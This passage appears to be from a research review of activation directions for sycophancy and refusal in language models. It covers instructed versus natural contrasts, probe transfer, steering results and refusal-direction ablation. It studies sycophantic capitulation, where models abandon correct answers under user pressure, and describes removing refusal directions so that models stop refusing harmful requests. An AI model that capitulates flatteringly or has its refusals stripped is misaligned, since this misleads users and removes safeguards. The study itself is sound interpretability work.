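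The direction therefore had a much larger effect on sycophantic agreement, but it also affected other behavior. A simple explanation is that the two sides of the contrast differ in whether the model agrees, not in whether the agreement is justified, so in the notation above it mostly yields a. In the factual contrast of Baez and colleagues, the user is always wrong, so agreeing always means endorsing a falsehood, and the direction contains a + f with no way to tell the parts apart. To separate them, researchers need justified agreement among the negative examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses data from Vennemeyer and colleagues in which genuine agreements make up 29% of the negatives, so a probe that has only learned to detect agreement misclassifies them.

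The reason sycophantic agreement was so much easier to remove is less clear. Buchan found that the activations for the two kinds of agreement varied along different directions, and that the steering direction overlapped about equally with both sets. But the two sets also cover different topics, such as pets and seasons in one and vaccines and evolution in the other. Steering may simply change a model's answers more easily on tea and coffee than on the shape of the Earth. Buchan's control split the activations at random, which mixes the topics. Splitting the topics at random instead would show whether the difference is related to sycophancy.

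The sycophancy in this study also depended heavily on the prompt, which told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and give its genuine opinion. On three of the sycophantic topics, the model agreed 93% of the time with that prompt, 5% with a neutral one and 2% when told to act as an expert. The contrast still counts as natural because the prompt doesn't tell the model to agree and is the same on both sides. But a direction from such data may apply mainly to the role that produced it. With the neutral prompt, a weaker version of the same steering cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of 3 points with the friendly prompt. Each figure is based on about 30 answers, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

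Giving in wrongly and changing an answer for good reason may also be linked within the model. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, used only examples of factual sycophancy to choose 1,000 of the billions of weights in Llama-3.1-8B, then set those weights to zero. The model then changed 38% of its answers under unsupported user pressure, down from 57%. It also responded less to good evidence. When it was wrong and a reliable source gave the right answer, the log-odds of that answer rose by 2.9 instead of 6.1. This experiment concerns weights, not directions, but it suggests that a capitulation direction may partly represent a general readiness to revise an answer. Testing this would require data that includes pushback from users who are right.

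### Topic, wording and labels

Natural sycophancy can vary with topic as well as with whether the user is right. Gemma gave in on 74% of the factual conversations that Baez and colleagues could classify, but on only 26% of the opinion ones. Its examples of holding firm on facts therefore come from a minority of the factual conversations, and these may well favor the facts on which it is most reliable.

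Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, removed the topic difference by comparing replies to the same trivia question under four kinds of pushback. A question supplied both sides of the contrast if the model gave in to an emotional appeal but not to a claim of expertise. They read the activations just before the second reply in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. In a pilot with 52 replies, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the data used to make it and 0.53 on held-out questions. With more data, the best results were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, at or near the level that shuffled labels could produce.

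Matching by question may have removed most of what made capitulation look detectable. But an unmatched analysis did little better, so the study doesn't establish that topic was the main problem. The models are also small, and the activations come from before the reply, when the model hasn't yet written anything sycophantic. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained probes to tell capitulating replies from firm ones in Gemma-3-4B and reached 99.6% accuracy in the residual stream. Yet steering with that probe's direction barely changed how often correct answers became incorrect (41.2%, against 40.7% without steering). Steering selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, reduced the rate to 34.4%. A probe can evidently detect capitulation almost perfectly from features that do little to cause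 it.

A direction taken from the model's own responses probably captures some of their wording as well as whether the model gives in. In one of the examples from Genadi and colleagues, the steered model apologizes and tells the user they are "absolutely correct" to question it, then repeats its original, correct answer. A model can therefore apologize without giving in, although the two usually appear together in natural data. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared several difference-in-means directions made from replies that gave in on multiple-choice questions. The direction that worked best came from replies to which the researchers had added a short statement of agreement or disagreement. This suggests that editing the responses can make a direction better for steering, even though it then reflects the model's own writing less faithfully.

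Label errors can be surprisingly harmless or quite damaging, depending on which replies they affect. If a fraction e of the examples on each side belongs on the other, and these are a random selection, the measured difference is

v′ = (1 − 2e) v

If the disagreements between GPT-5 and the human annotator are random, their 88% agreement is not a major concern. Random errors in 12% of the labels make the direction 24% shorter but don't change where it points, and scaling it to length 1 removes the difference in length.

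Systematic labeling errors change the direction. Aamir and Bin Adil found that searching a reply for the correct answer missed many capitulations, because a model that abandons the correct answer, Mars, by saying "it's not Mars, it's Venus" still mentions Mars. Having another language model judge the final answer raised the measured capitulation rate by about 18 percentage points in Qwen and 24 in Llama. Searching for the answer would put many capitulations that mention it among the firm replies, so the resulting direction would partly represent whether a reply mentions the original answer. Replies that withdraw the answer without giving another also need their own label. Llama did this in 8.2% of cases and Qwen in 1.4%, so counting these replies as capitulation would give the two models' directions different meanings.

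### What to compare a low cosine with

It is tempting to compare the cosine between an instructed and a natural direction with 1 and to blame the instruction for the shortfall. The results from Llama-3.1-8B show why this is a mistake. Its two natural directions have a cosine of −0.11, so no instructed direction could agree closely with both. For two directions with cosine ρ, the highest cosine that a third can have with both at once is

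√((1 + ρ) / 2)

This gives 0.67 for Llama and 0.96 for Gemma. In Llama, even an ideal instructed direction, exactly halfway between the two natural ones, would look mediocre, and one that matched either natural direction perfectly would be almost perpendicular to the other.

The earlier worked example leads to the same conclusion. The instructed direction t + i and the natural direction t + c had a cosine of 0.5. Two natural directions with different topic parts, t + c₁ and t + c₂, also have a cosine of 0.5 if all the parts are equally long, so the instruction makes the directions no more different than a change of topic would. It would be reasonable to suspect the instruction if the instructed direction had a lower cosine with the natural directions than they had with each other. For instance, doubling the instruction part would lower the instructed direction's cosine with each natural direction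 to 0.32.

The relevant baseline is therefore the cosine between natural directions for the same behavior, made from different data but in the same model, at the same layer and token position. This cosine can change a lot with token position. Vennemeyer and colleagues, who used supplied answers rather than the model's own, compared a direction from arithmetic with one from general claims in Llama-3.3-70B. The cosine was 0.68 at the last token of the reply and −0.12 two tokens earlier, where the directions were also much worse at detecting the behavior.

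Noise also lowers the cosine between two directions. Dividing the observed cosine by √(s₁s₂) roughly corrects for this, where s₁ is the typical cosine between directions computed from separate samples of the first kind of data, and s₂ is the same for the second kind. The correction matters for instructed contrasts because their directions become stable with few samples. Suppose s₁ is 0.98 for instructed data, s₂ is 0.70 for natural data, and the instructed and natural directions have a cosine of 0.50. The corrected value is about 0.60, so part of the apparent disagreement came from noise in the natural data.

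Shapira and colleagues used this kind of baseline for weights. Repeating their selection of 1,000 sycophancy weights with new samples reproduced 70–85% of them. When they selected weights from examples of updating on reliable sources instead, about a third of the 1,000 matched the sycophancy weights.

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) directly compared instructed and uninstructed sycophancy. It studied three motives for agreeing with people, which were warmth, the wish for approval and the fear of conflict. Each was induced in Gemma-2-9B with a persona prompt and, separately, with situations that contained no persona. For each motive, the cosine between the two resulting directions was only 0.08 to 0.12. But there were just 20 situations per motive, so the uninstructed directions may be noisy, and each motive had its own kind of situation, such as a hostile person for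 fear of conflict. Two separate sets of uninstructed situations might also have given low cosines, so without that comparison the low values can't be attributed to the persona prompts.

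## Instructed sycophancy directions tested on other sycophancy data

A low cosine similarity doesn't show how well an instructed direction works on uninstructed sycophancy, which has to be tested on other data. Researchers have run parts of this test. They have used directions from instructed characters to score answers in other sycophancy datasets and compared such directions with supplied-answer directions in steering. None of the studies below compares an instructed sycophancy direction with a natural one on the same uninstructed cases.

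### Using characters to detect sycophancy

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had the small model Llama 3.2-3B play ten characters. Five flatter or give way (yes-man, flatterer, people-pleaser, cheerleader and enabler), and five push back (critic, skeptic, contrarian, blunt advisor and tough-love mentor). The default assistant served as a reference point. Each character had two versions of its instructions and answered the same 12 questions. In one question, a user suspects that a coworker criticized a proposal out of jealousy and asks the model to confirm it.

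A character's role vector is the average activation at layer 14 over that character's responses, a method from Lu and colleagues. The contrast direction is the average role vector of the five flattering characters minus that of the five critical ones.

This is an instructed contrast, but it is looser than the one behind a persona vector for sycophancy, because a yes-man and a tough-love mentor differ in warmth and tone as well as in how readily they agree. Mahadik and Skapars also do not describe using a judge to discard responses in which the model failed to play its part.

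They then ran a principal component analysis on the role vectors. This finds the direction along which the vectors vary most (PC1), then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation (PC2), and so on. Mahadik and Skapars call the result unsupervised because the calculation doesn't use the labels "flattering" and "critical", but they had picked the characters to form two opposed groups. If the gap between the group averages is g, it adds ‖g‖²/4 to the variance along g, and PC1 will point roughly along g whenever this added variance is much larger than the variance within the groups. PC1 did separate the two groups cleanly, so it is probably close to the contrast direction, and good results from the two directions should count as one finding.

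### Five datasets

Mahadik and Skapars tested these directions on five sycophancy datasets. The activations again come from the model's own responses, but they don't explain how each dataset elicits sycophancy. They mention "evaluation instructions" without giving them, so the model could have been told to flatter in any of the five. The last column of the table is therefore a judgment based on what is known about the datasets. The three OEQ sets come from ELEPHANT, a 2025 benchmark by Cheng and colleagues built around open-ended requests for personal advice.

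| Dataset | Training / test examples | What counts as sycophantic | How the sycophancy probably arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy Dataset | 120 / 30 | Not described | Unclear |
| Open-Ended Sycophancy | 84 / 22 | Going along with the user's view | Mild pressure from a stated opinion |
| OEQ Validation | 160 / 40 | Comforting or affirming the user | Unprompted |
| OEQ Indirectness | 160 / 40 | Hedging instead of giving clear advice | Unprompted |
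| OEQ Framing | 160 / 40 | Accepting the user's assumptions | Unprompted |

In the first test, Mahadik and Skapars scored each response by its projection onto a direction, with no training on the dataset. The contrast direction and PC1 transferred best and most consistently. Later components worked on only some datasets.

Small test sets limit what this shows. For a detector that only guesses, the standard error of the AUROC is

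√((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋))

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of sycophantic and non-sycophantic examples. With 20 of each, this is 0.09, so a useless detector would usually score between 0.32 and 0.68. On Open-Ended Sycophancy, with 11 of each, the range is 0.25 to 0.75. A moderate AUROC on one dataset therefore means little, and agreement across datasets counts for more.

The subject matter may also have helped, because the questions for the characters are mostly about quarrels, rejected ideas and risky plans, which are also typical of requests for personal advice. The characters' directions may therefore suit the three ELEPHANT sets better than data in which a user disputes a fact.

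### Characters as coordinates for trained probes

In the second test, Mahadik and Skapars trained probes on each dataset and scored them on all five. One version of the probe used the full activation, and the other used only the activation's projections onto the first three components from the characters.

The sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, with full-activation probes transferring well within each cluster and poorly between them. Mahadik and Skapars don't say which datasets are in each cluster, but a reasonable guess is that the three ELEPHANT datasets form one. Those three may share questions as well as a style of request, which would make transfer among them easier. The five deception datasets in the same study showed no such clear grouping.

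Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters are real or result from how they built the character directions. The second explanation seems unlikely, since the clusters appear in probes that never used those directions. The clusters could still come from the datasets, which differ in topic, format and labeling as well as in the kind of sycophancy. Baez and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for factual and opinion sycophancy in another Llama model, which makes a real difference between subtypes plausible.

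Using the three character coordinates improved transfer for most pairs of datasets, with the biggest gains between clusters, but sometimes made probes worse on the dataset they were trained on. We would expect both results if the character directions remove much of what is specific to each dataset. Suppose that sycophantic and other answers differ by t + 3c₁ in one dataset and by t + 3c₂ in another, where t is the shared trait part, c₁ and c₂ are specific to each dataset, and all the parts are perpendicular and have length 1. A probe along t + 3c₁, scaled to length 1, separates the average sycophantic and other answers by 3.16 on its own dataset but by only 0.32 on the other. An instructed direction t + i, where i comes from the instruction, separates them by 0.71 on both when scaled the same way. This is much less than the probe's separation on its own dataset but more than twice its separation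 on the other, even though i makes up half of the instructed direction's squared length.

An instructed direction could therefore be useful for detecting sycophancy even when it doesn't closely match the natural one. The part of the direction that comes from the instruction barely affects detection if ordinary answers don't vary along it.

The small number of coordinates could also explain the result. A full activation in this model has 3,072 numbers, and the largest sycophancy training set has 160 examples, so a linear probe can fit almost any labels. A probe with three coordinates is much less able to do this, whether or not the coordinates come from characters. Mahadik and Skapars included two controls, a single random direction and the dataset's principal components. The random direction is too easy to beat because it provides only one coordinate, which usually carries little information.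 The principal components are a fairer control, but the paper bases its conclusions on the comparison with full activations.

The directions may also detect something broader than sycophancy. When Mahadik and Skapars combined the flattering characters with deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, the resulting components improved transfer for many pairs across both behaviors. A shared component could be related to dishonesty, or just to playing a dubious character. Mahadik and Skapars repeated the main tests on Llama 3-8B with broadly similar results, but regard these as secondary because they had developed the characters on the smaller model.

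Luikham found that deception detection transferred better from spontaneous to instructed cases than the reverse. Nobody scored the dataset probes on the characters' responses, so this study can't show whether the same is true of sycophancy. A monitor also needs a cutoff, which AUROC doesn't test. A cutoff set midway between the yes-man's scores and the contrarian's could be badly placed for the ordinary assistant, whose scores probably cover a much narrower range.

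A direction may work less well when it is transferred between a character and the assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the same trait, such as assertiveness, had different directions when its vector was recomputed with the model playing different personas. These differences were accompanied by differences in steering and in how well probes worked. That study started from the default assistant and moved to other personas, while Mahadik and Skapars started from characters and moved to other data, but the same mismatch could arise.

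### Steering with skeptics and peacekeepers

Steering research on sycophancy started with supplied answers, in 2023 experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat that computed a vector by averaging the activation differences between paired sycophantic and non-sycophantic texts. Adding the vector made the model endorse a user's plan to eat dessert at every meal and lowered its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Subtracting the vector made the model less sycophantic but sometimes led to factual errors, apparently because the model became more disagreeable in general.

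*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared a vector made by Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice method with existing role vectors from Lu and colleagues. The multiple-choice vector came from about 2,000 pairs of supplied answers to survey questions about politics and language research. The role vectors covered three critical roles (skeptic, devil's advocate and judge) and three conformist ones (peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator). Each role vector is the role's average activation minus the default assistant's, and none used data labeled for sycophancy.

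Kelkar and colleagues tested the vectors on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. A user states a philosophical view, and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches that view. Each of the 300 questions appeared in both answer orders. The main measure is the log-odds of the matching answer just before the model chooses. All vectors had length 1 before scaling. The researchers chose each vector's strength and sign on half the questions and tested it on the rest. The selected strengths were 2,000 for most vectors on Gemma and 200 on Qwen, whose activations are smaller.

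| Direction | Gemma: log-odds | Gemma: matching answers (points) | Qwen: log-odds | Qwen: matching answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied answers | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Peacekeeper | −0.05 | +1.8 | −0.71 (away from role) | +0.1 (away from role) |
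| Pacifist | +0.10 | +0.3 | Model broke down | Model broke down |
| Collaborator | +0.05 | +1.7 | −0.03 (away from role) | −1.7 (away from role) |
| Ten random vectors, positive sign | −0.15 ± 0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 ± 0.91 | −1.6 |
| Ten random vectors, negative sign | −0.22 ± 0.16 | −0.5 | −1.10 ± 0.83 | −5.3 |

On average, the three critical roles lowered the log-odds 68% as much as the supplied-answer vector in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. The Gemma figure has better support, because the supplied-answer vector and all three critical roles lie at least about 2.5 standard deviations below the average for random vectors. In Qwen, they are only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations below it, so a random vector of the same length would fairly often lower the log-odds as much. The study's significance tests don't address this, because they measure whether steering changed the answers at all, not whether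 it changed them more than a random vector would.

The ranking also depends on the measure. When the measure was how often the model chose the answer that matched the user's view, the critical roles achieved 103% of the supplied-answer vector's reduction in Gemma and 62% in Qwen. Gemma started at 59.7%, and all four vectors brought it to between 50% and 51%, which is what a model that ignored the user's view would score. A model that always picked the same letter would also score 50%, and Gemma strongly preferred option A, so the count can't show which vector is strongest there. In Qwen, the judge vector reduced the log-odds almost as much as the skeptic vector but changed far fewer answers, so much of its effect was to make the model less certain.

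### When the user is right

The philosophical questions can't test whether steering makes a model reject true statements, so Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true claims, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and eight false ones, such as that water is an element. In the first version of the paper, a keyword search counted 14 of the 16 answers as correct with the judge vector, 13 with the skeptic vector and 9 with the supplied-answer vector. Kelkar and colleagues concluded that the role vectors preserved accuracy while the supplied-answer vector harmed it.

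The revised version retracts the claim of that advantage. An AI model reread the saved answers and gave the supplied-answer vector, the judge, the skeptic and the unsteered model 16 out of 16 each. The devil's advocate got 13, with three answers unresolved. The keyword search had counted an explicit agreement that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging.

These results therefore don't show that role vectors are safer than supplied answers when the user is right, and they give little evidence that either is safe. A model that wrongly rejected one true claim in ten would still get all eight right 43% of the time. The claims are also easy, and Buchan found that steering against agreement disturbs some true statements more than others.

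### Why conformist roles did so little

Steering Gemma toward conformist roles such as the peacekeeper may increase sycophancy slightly, but by much less than steering toward critical roles such as the skeptic reduces it. The three conformist roles raised the log-odds by an average of 0.03, while the random vectors lowered them slightly.

The evidence for this asymmetry comes mainly from Gemma, as Qwen adds little. Qwen already chose the matching answer 84% of the time, which left limited room for an increase. The selected strengths for the peacekeeper and the collaborator were negative, so the reported results come from steering away from those roles. The pacifist vector made the model repeat itself.

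One possible reason is that the vectors are measured from the default assistant. If s is the amount of sycophancy in an average activation, the share of a role vector that lies along sycophancy is

(s_role − s_default) / ‖role − default‖

If the default assistant were already about as accommodating as a peacekeeper, the numerator would be close to zero. The vector would then mostly contain other features of the role, and scaling it to length 1 would enlarge them. Mahadik and Skapars's contrast direction avoids this problem because it subtracts critical characters from flattering ones and doesn't depend on the default assistant, but they used it only for detection.

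The choice of roles may matter just as much. A pacifist or a collaborator doesn't have to tell a philosopher that they are right. Kelkar and colleagues didn't test a yes-man, a flatterer, or a persona vector made from instructions to be sycophantic, which would be the most direct instructed contrast. Their study shows what a general change of character can do, but provides less evidence about instructed sycophancy.

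The role names also don't reliably predict the effect. Kelkar and colleagues left two other critical roles, the contrarian and the scientist, out of their averages. In Gemma, steering toward these roles reduced sycophancy. In Qwen, the selected strengths were negative, and steering away from the contrarian lowered the log-odds by 2.27, as much as steering toward the devil's advocate. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a critical character causes the reduction in Qwen. Together with the random-vector results, it suggests that strong steering in many directions makes Qwen less confident in the matching answer.

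The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the supplied-answer vector, with absolute cosines below 0.17 for every role in both models. This small overlap can't easily explain the steering effects. In Gemma, the skeptic vector had a cosine of +0.06 with the supplied-answer vector, which points toward sycophancy. If effects added up along that vector, steering with the skeptic vector would raise the log-odds by about 0.05, but it lowered them by 0.71. In Qwen, the cosine was −0.10 and the expected drop under the same assumption was 0.2, but the observed drop was 1.82.

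As in Luikham's results for lying, nearly perpendicular directions can push a model toward the same choice. Some of the difference in direction probably comes from how the vectors were made, since the supplied-answer vector comes from a single answer letter and the role vectors come from whole responses. Part of each role vector is also the move away from the default assistant. In Gemma, the judge and peacekeeper vectors have a cosine of 0.65, even though only one of them reduced sycophancy.

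### Adding a spoken agreement

The test in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* keeps the situation fixed and changes the wording of the supplied replies. It follows a setup from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), in which a model answers a factual multiple-choice question correctly, the user insists that the answer is wrong, and the model answers again. OLMo-3-7B, an open model, switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and 32% of the time afterwards. Blank and colleagues found no overt examples of this kind of sycophancy in the training data.

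The appendix to *Shaping & Monitoring* compares three directions by how well they steer OLMo-3-7B:

- The letter-only direction contrasts pairs of supplied replies to the same challenged question. One reply gives in and the other holds firm, and each consists of nothing but the answer letter.
- The spoken direction uses the same kind of pairs but adds a short statement. The reply that gives in might start by saying that the user is right and apologizing, and the firm one by saying that the model disagrees and is confident.
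- The training direction subtracts the model's average activation before the preference training from its average afterward, on conversations in which the trained model gave in.

Of the three directions, the spoken one worked best for steering. It moved the share of changed answers between 90% and 0%, and replies stayed more coherent than with the other two. A random direction lowered the share only to 43%. Each direction was applied at the layer where it had the largest effect, so the result doesn't depend on using a layer that happened to suit one of them.

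The first two are supplied-answer contrasts, so the comparison can't show whether instructed or natural data produce better steering. The training direction involves conversations in which the model actually gave in, but it is the difference between two versions of the model, so it also contains whatever else the training changed, such as style and reasoning. Its weaker performance is therefore weak evidence of how a natural contrast would do.

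The range down to 0% also needs some caution, because the first answer in Blank and colleagues' setup is always correct, so a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score. The spoken direction contrasts agreeing with disagreeing, much like Buchan's direction, and could make the model ignore justified corrections too. This comparison included no users who were right.

### Does the wording explain the stronger steering?

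In a simple model, the letter-only direction would be g, the part of the activations that represents giving in, and the spoken direction would be g + w, where w represents the words of agreement or apology. As in the earlier worked example, if g and w are perpendicular and equally long, the spoken direction at length 1 pushes only 0.71 times as far along g as the letter-only direction. If the wording added nothing to the effect, we'd expect the spoken direction to need more strength for the same effect and to disturb the text more. It did better than the letter-only direction, so something in this model must be wrong.

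w may help cause the behavior. If steering makes a model begin with an apology, the model has already written that it was wrong, and repeating its original answer would contradict its own text. Steering would change the first few words, and ordinary text prediction would produce much of what follows. *Shaping & Monitoring* offers weak evidence for this. A language model described the tokens that most activated each of the three directions. In the first eight layers, only the spoken direction had descriptions related to stance or agreement, and it responded to the opening words of its own training replies. At other layers, the descriptions of all three directions were mostly about formatting, stock phrases and the boundaries of text.

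Alternatively, the letter-only direction may be a poor estimate of g. A one-letter reply gives the model hardly any text in which to represent that it is giving in, and the letter shows this only when compared with the model's earlier answer and the user's complaint. A reply that states the stance in words makes it explicit over several tokens, so the average may contain more of g as well as more of w. The wording would then improve the measurement without causing the model to give in.

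The spoken replies may also be closer to what the model writes. *Shaping & Monitoring* describes a separate direction made from 4,706 conversations in which OLMo gave its own second answer. The model capitulated in 2,217 of them and held firm in the rest, so this is a natural contrast. The researchers tested the direction on supplied replies built from short templates of agreement and disagreement, averaging the activations only over the words before the answer letter. It distinguished the two kinds of reply with an AUROC of 0.981. This is direct evidence that a direction from natural data transfers to supplied data. The study used this direction for training and monitoring but left it out of the steering comparison, where it would have been the most interesting one to include.

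Other steering results show that a model's tone can change while its choice stays the same. Genadi and colleagues' steered model apologized and then repeated its correct answer. In an example from Kelkar and colleagues, a user speaks as the philosopher John Locke. Unsteered Gemma opens with flattery, and Gemma steered toward the skeptic respectfully disagrees, but the recorded choice between the two answers is the same. Their main test also measures the log-odds before the model has written anything, so the drop in Gemma can't result from the model having already written that it disagrees. Steering can therefore affect a choice without first changing the wording, although wording may explain why the effects are so much larger when the model writes a reply first.

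Strong steering doesn't make the spoken direction a good detector either. On preference-training replies that a judge had labeled sycophantic, its top-activating tokens looked no different from those of a random direction. Removing 30,000 training pairs it had flagged reduced the trained model's sycophancy only slightly. This is a hard test, since the judge found sycophancy in less than 1% of the data and few of the conversations contain pushback. Still, steering well isn't enough reason to use a direction as a monitor.

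Explicit wording probably accounts for part of the stronger steering, but the comparison doesn't show how much. An experiment that varied the wording and the answer independently would separate their effects. Half of the replies that give in would apologize, and half would change the answer without comment. Half of the firm replies would also apologize for the confusion. If steering along the direction for apologizing alone changed answers, the wording would be a cause. If only the direction for changing the answer had that effect, the explicit wording would have helped mainly by making the model's stance easier to measure.

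## Refusal directions from real refusals and from orders to refuse

The usual natural contrast for refusal compares refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, so it confounds what the model does with what the user asks for. Refusal should otherwise be easier to study than sycophancy, because chat models refuse often and in recognizable words, and an order to refuse is simple. Most of the evidence below concerns this confound or the effect of orders on refusal, and bears only indirectly on how instructed and natural directions compare. Only two results, both brief, compare them directly.

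### Harmful requests against harmless ones

*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) follows the standard method, which Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. It computes the difference in mean activations between 180 harmful requests from four safety benchmarks and 180 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. A typical harmful request asks for a guide to making and spreading malware, and a typical harmless one asks for five factors that influence learning. The activations come from the tokens that follow the request and introduce the assistant's turn. These tokens are the same for every request, so their activations should depend less on the request's wording and more on the reply the model is about to give.

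No prompt orders the model to refuse, so this is a natural contrast. But the researcher sorts the cases by request, relying on the model to refuse the harmful ones and answer the harmless ones, so refusal always coincides with a harmful request. If a harmful request adds a vector m to the activation and preparing to refuse adds a vector r, the difference in means is m + r, plus whatever else separates the two sets of requests, such as topic and tone.

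A steering test can't distinguish r from m, because adding r might make the model refuse directly, and adding m might make a harmless request look harmful to the model, which would then refuse for its usual reason. Detection has the same problem. A probe that detects only whether a request is harmful will predict refusals very well in data where harmful requests and refusals always occur together.

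### Sorting by request and by response

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, sort cases in both ways, which gives four groups:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request it should refuse | HR (harmful, refused) | HC (harmful, complied) |
| Benign request | BR (benign, refused) | BC (benign, complied) |

The BR group contains the over-refusals. These often occur when a user asks an innocent question in alarming words, such as how to "annihilate the bed bugs" at home.

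If the initials also stand for each group's average activation, the usual contrast is the sum of two steps:

HR − BC = (HR − HC) + (HC − BC) = (HR − BR) + (BR − BC)

HR − HC is the difference between refusing and answering harmful requests, and BR − BC is the same difference for benign requests. Both vary the response while holding the type of request fixed, so both equal r in the simple model above. HC − BC and HR − BR vary the type of request while holding the response fixed, so both equal m.

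Joad and colleagues compared several of these directions in Gemma-2-9B. The benign-refusal direction, BR − BC, had an average cosine of only about 0.10 with the usual direction, HR − BC. Noise explains little of this. Separate estimates of the usual direction had a typical cosine of 0.92 with each other, and separate estimates of the benign-refusal direction had one of 0.77, so correcting for noise raises 0.10 to just 0.12. If m and r are perpendicular, the cosine between r and m + r is

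‖r‖ / √(‖m‖² + ‖r‖²)

and a value of 0.10 means that r is about a tenth as long as m. The usual "refusal direction" would then be almost entirely a direction for harm.

The other contrasts don't fit this simple account, because refusing a harmful request evidently differs from refusing a benign one. If refusing added the same vector r to every request, HR − HC would point the same way as BR − BC, but their cosine was only 0.28. HR − HC also had a cosine of 0.47 with the usual direction, well above 0.10.

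The groups may also differ in ways that the labels miss. The harmful requests that a model answers are probably less blatant than those it refuses, so HR − HC may still contain some of m. Benign refusals probably also have different causes. A direction made from benign refusals in XSTest, a benchmark of requests that sound dangerous, had a cosine of 0.53 with the usual direction from a large general pool, but only 0.15 with the benign-refusal direction from that pool. A model that refuses a request about killing bed bugs may do so because the request resembles a harmful one, while many benign refusals in the general pool may have nothing to do with harm. The XSTest direction is based on just 23 refusals, so this is only suggestive.

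The four groups therefore separate refusal from the dataset's label of harm, but not from the model's judgment of harm. To separate refusal from that judgment, researchers need refusals that have another cause.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues assembled 11 categories of refusal from four datasets. Six involve safety or policy, such as crime, hate speech and professional advice. Two involve things the model can't do or be, such as drawing a picture or having hit someone. Two involve requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. They call the eleventh category over-refusal. For each category, they subtracted the average activation over 32 benign requests that the model answered from the average over 32 requests that it refused.

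The over-refusal category is probably misnamed. An appendix describes its refused requests as XSTest's unsafe requests, and the pool of 128 is far larger than the few dozen benign XSTest requests that the model refused. The category's direction also has a cosine of about 0.7 with the direction for crime. The direction is best treated as another one for harmful requests.

In Gemma, the only model with published cosines, the cosines between directions for different categories are typically 0.4 to 0.6 and range from −0.06 to 0.92. The seven directions from harmful or policy-violating requests have an average cosine of 0.71 with each other, and the four from impossible, incomplete or indeterminate requests average 0.64. The average between the two clusters is 0.42. Repeated estimates for a single category have cosines of 0.97 to 0.99, so estimation noise doesn't explain the differences between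 categories.

Two refusal directions can have a cosine of 0.5 just because they share a benign set, so this value does not by itself show that refusal is half shared. Ten of the 11 directions subtract the average of requests from the same benign pool. Suppose the averages for two kinds of refusal and for the benign answers are all the same distance apart. They form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions are the sides that meet at the benign corner, at 60 degrees. Their cosine is 0.5, even though the two kinds of refusal resemble each other no more than either resembles an ordinary answer.

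Differences between datasets may also contribute. All four categories in the second cluster come from CoCoNot, while the shared benign requests come from another dataset, WildGuardMix. CoCoNot's own safety category has an average cosine of 0.64 with those four. The WildGuardMix safety category, which takes both sides of its contrast from WildGuardMix, averages 0.24 with them, and XSTest, which has its own benign requests, averages 0.12. Joad and colleagues correctly point out that the clusters don't simply follow the datasets, since CoCoNot's safety category falls in the safety cluster. But some of that category's similarity to the other CoCoNot categories could come from how CoCoNot's requests are written.

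### The same trade-off in different words

Joad and colleagues then steered Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B toward refusal with each of the 11 directions. Their test set had 50 requests from each of the four groups, so the unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful requests and half of the benign ones. At the main steering strength, Gemma refused 92–100% of the harmful requests and 93–100% of the benign ones with every direction. The results were mostly the same for the other models, although the direction for incomplete requests had little effect on Qwen.

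Identical results at that strength mean little, because any direction that makes a model refuse nearly everything will produce them. Weaker steering is more informative. At one intermediate strength, the crime direction made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful and 66% of benign requests. The direction for requests that treat the model as human produced almost the same rates, 100% and 66%, at twice the strength. So the directions seem to have a similar trade-off between refusing harmful and benign requests, but at different strengths. These figures need some caution because over-refusal in the series starts well below the 50% that the test set guarantees without steering, so the series may have used other requests.

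The wording of the refusals varied much more. When steered with the direction for humanizing requests, Gemma answered a question about stealing from an old lady by explaining that it is an AI and can't steal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand the question. A language model classified the reasons the steered models gave on 25 harmful requests per direction. Gemma cited limited ability every time with the directions for humanizing and unsupported requests, and most often cited safety with all seven directions in the other cluster. Llama was less consistent. For three of the four directions from impossible, incomplete or indeterminate requests, no single reason accounted for even half of its responses.

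Refusal directions were less interchangeable in experiments that removed them. After Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety refusals, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests but still refused many incomplete or impossible ones. In Gemma, removing most single-category directions had little effect on refusals overall, whereas removing a direction derived from mixed categories had a broad effect. Many directions can make a model refuse, but its ordinary refusals don't depend on all of them.

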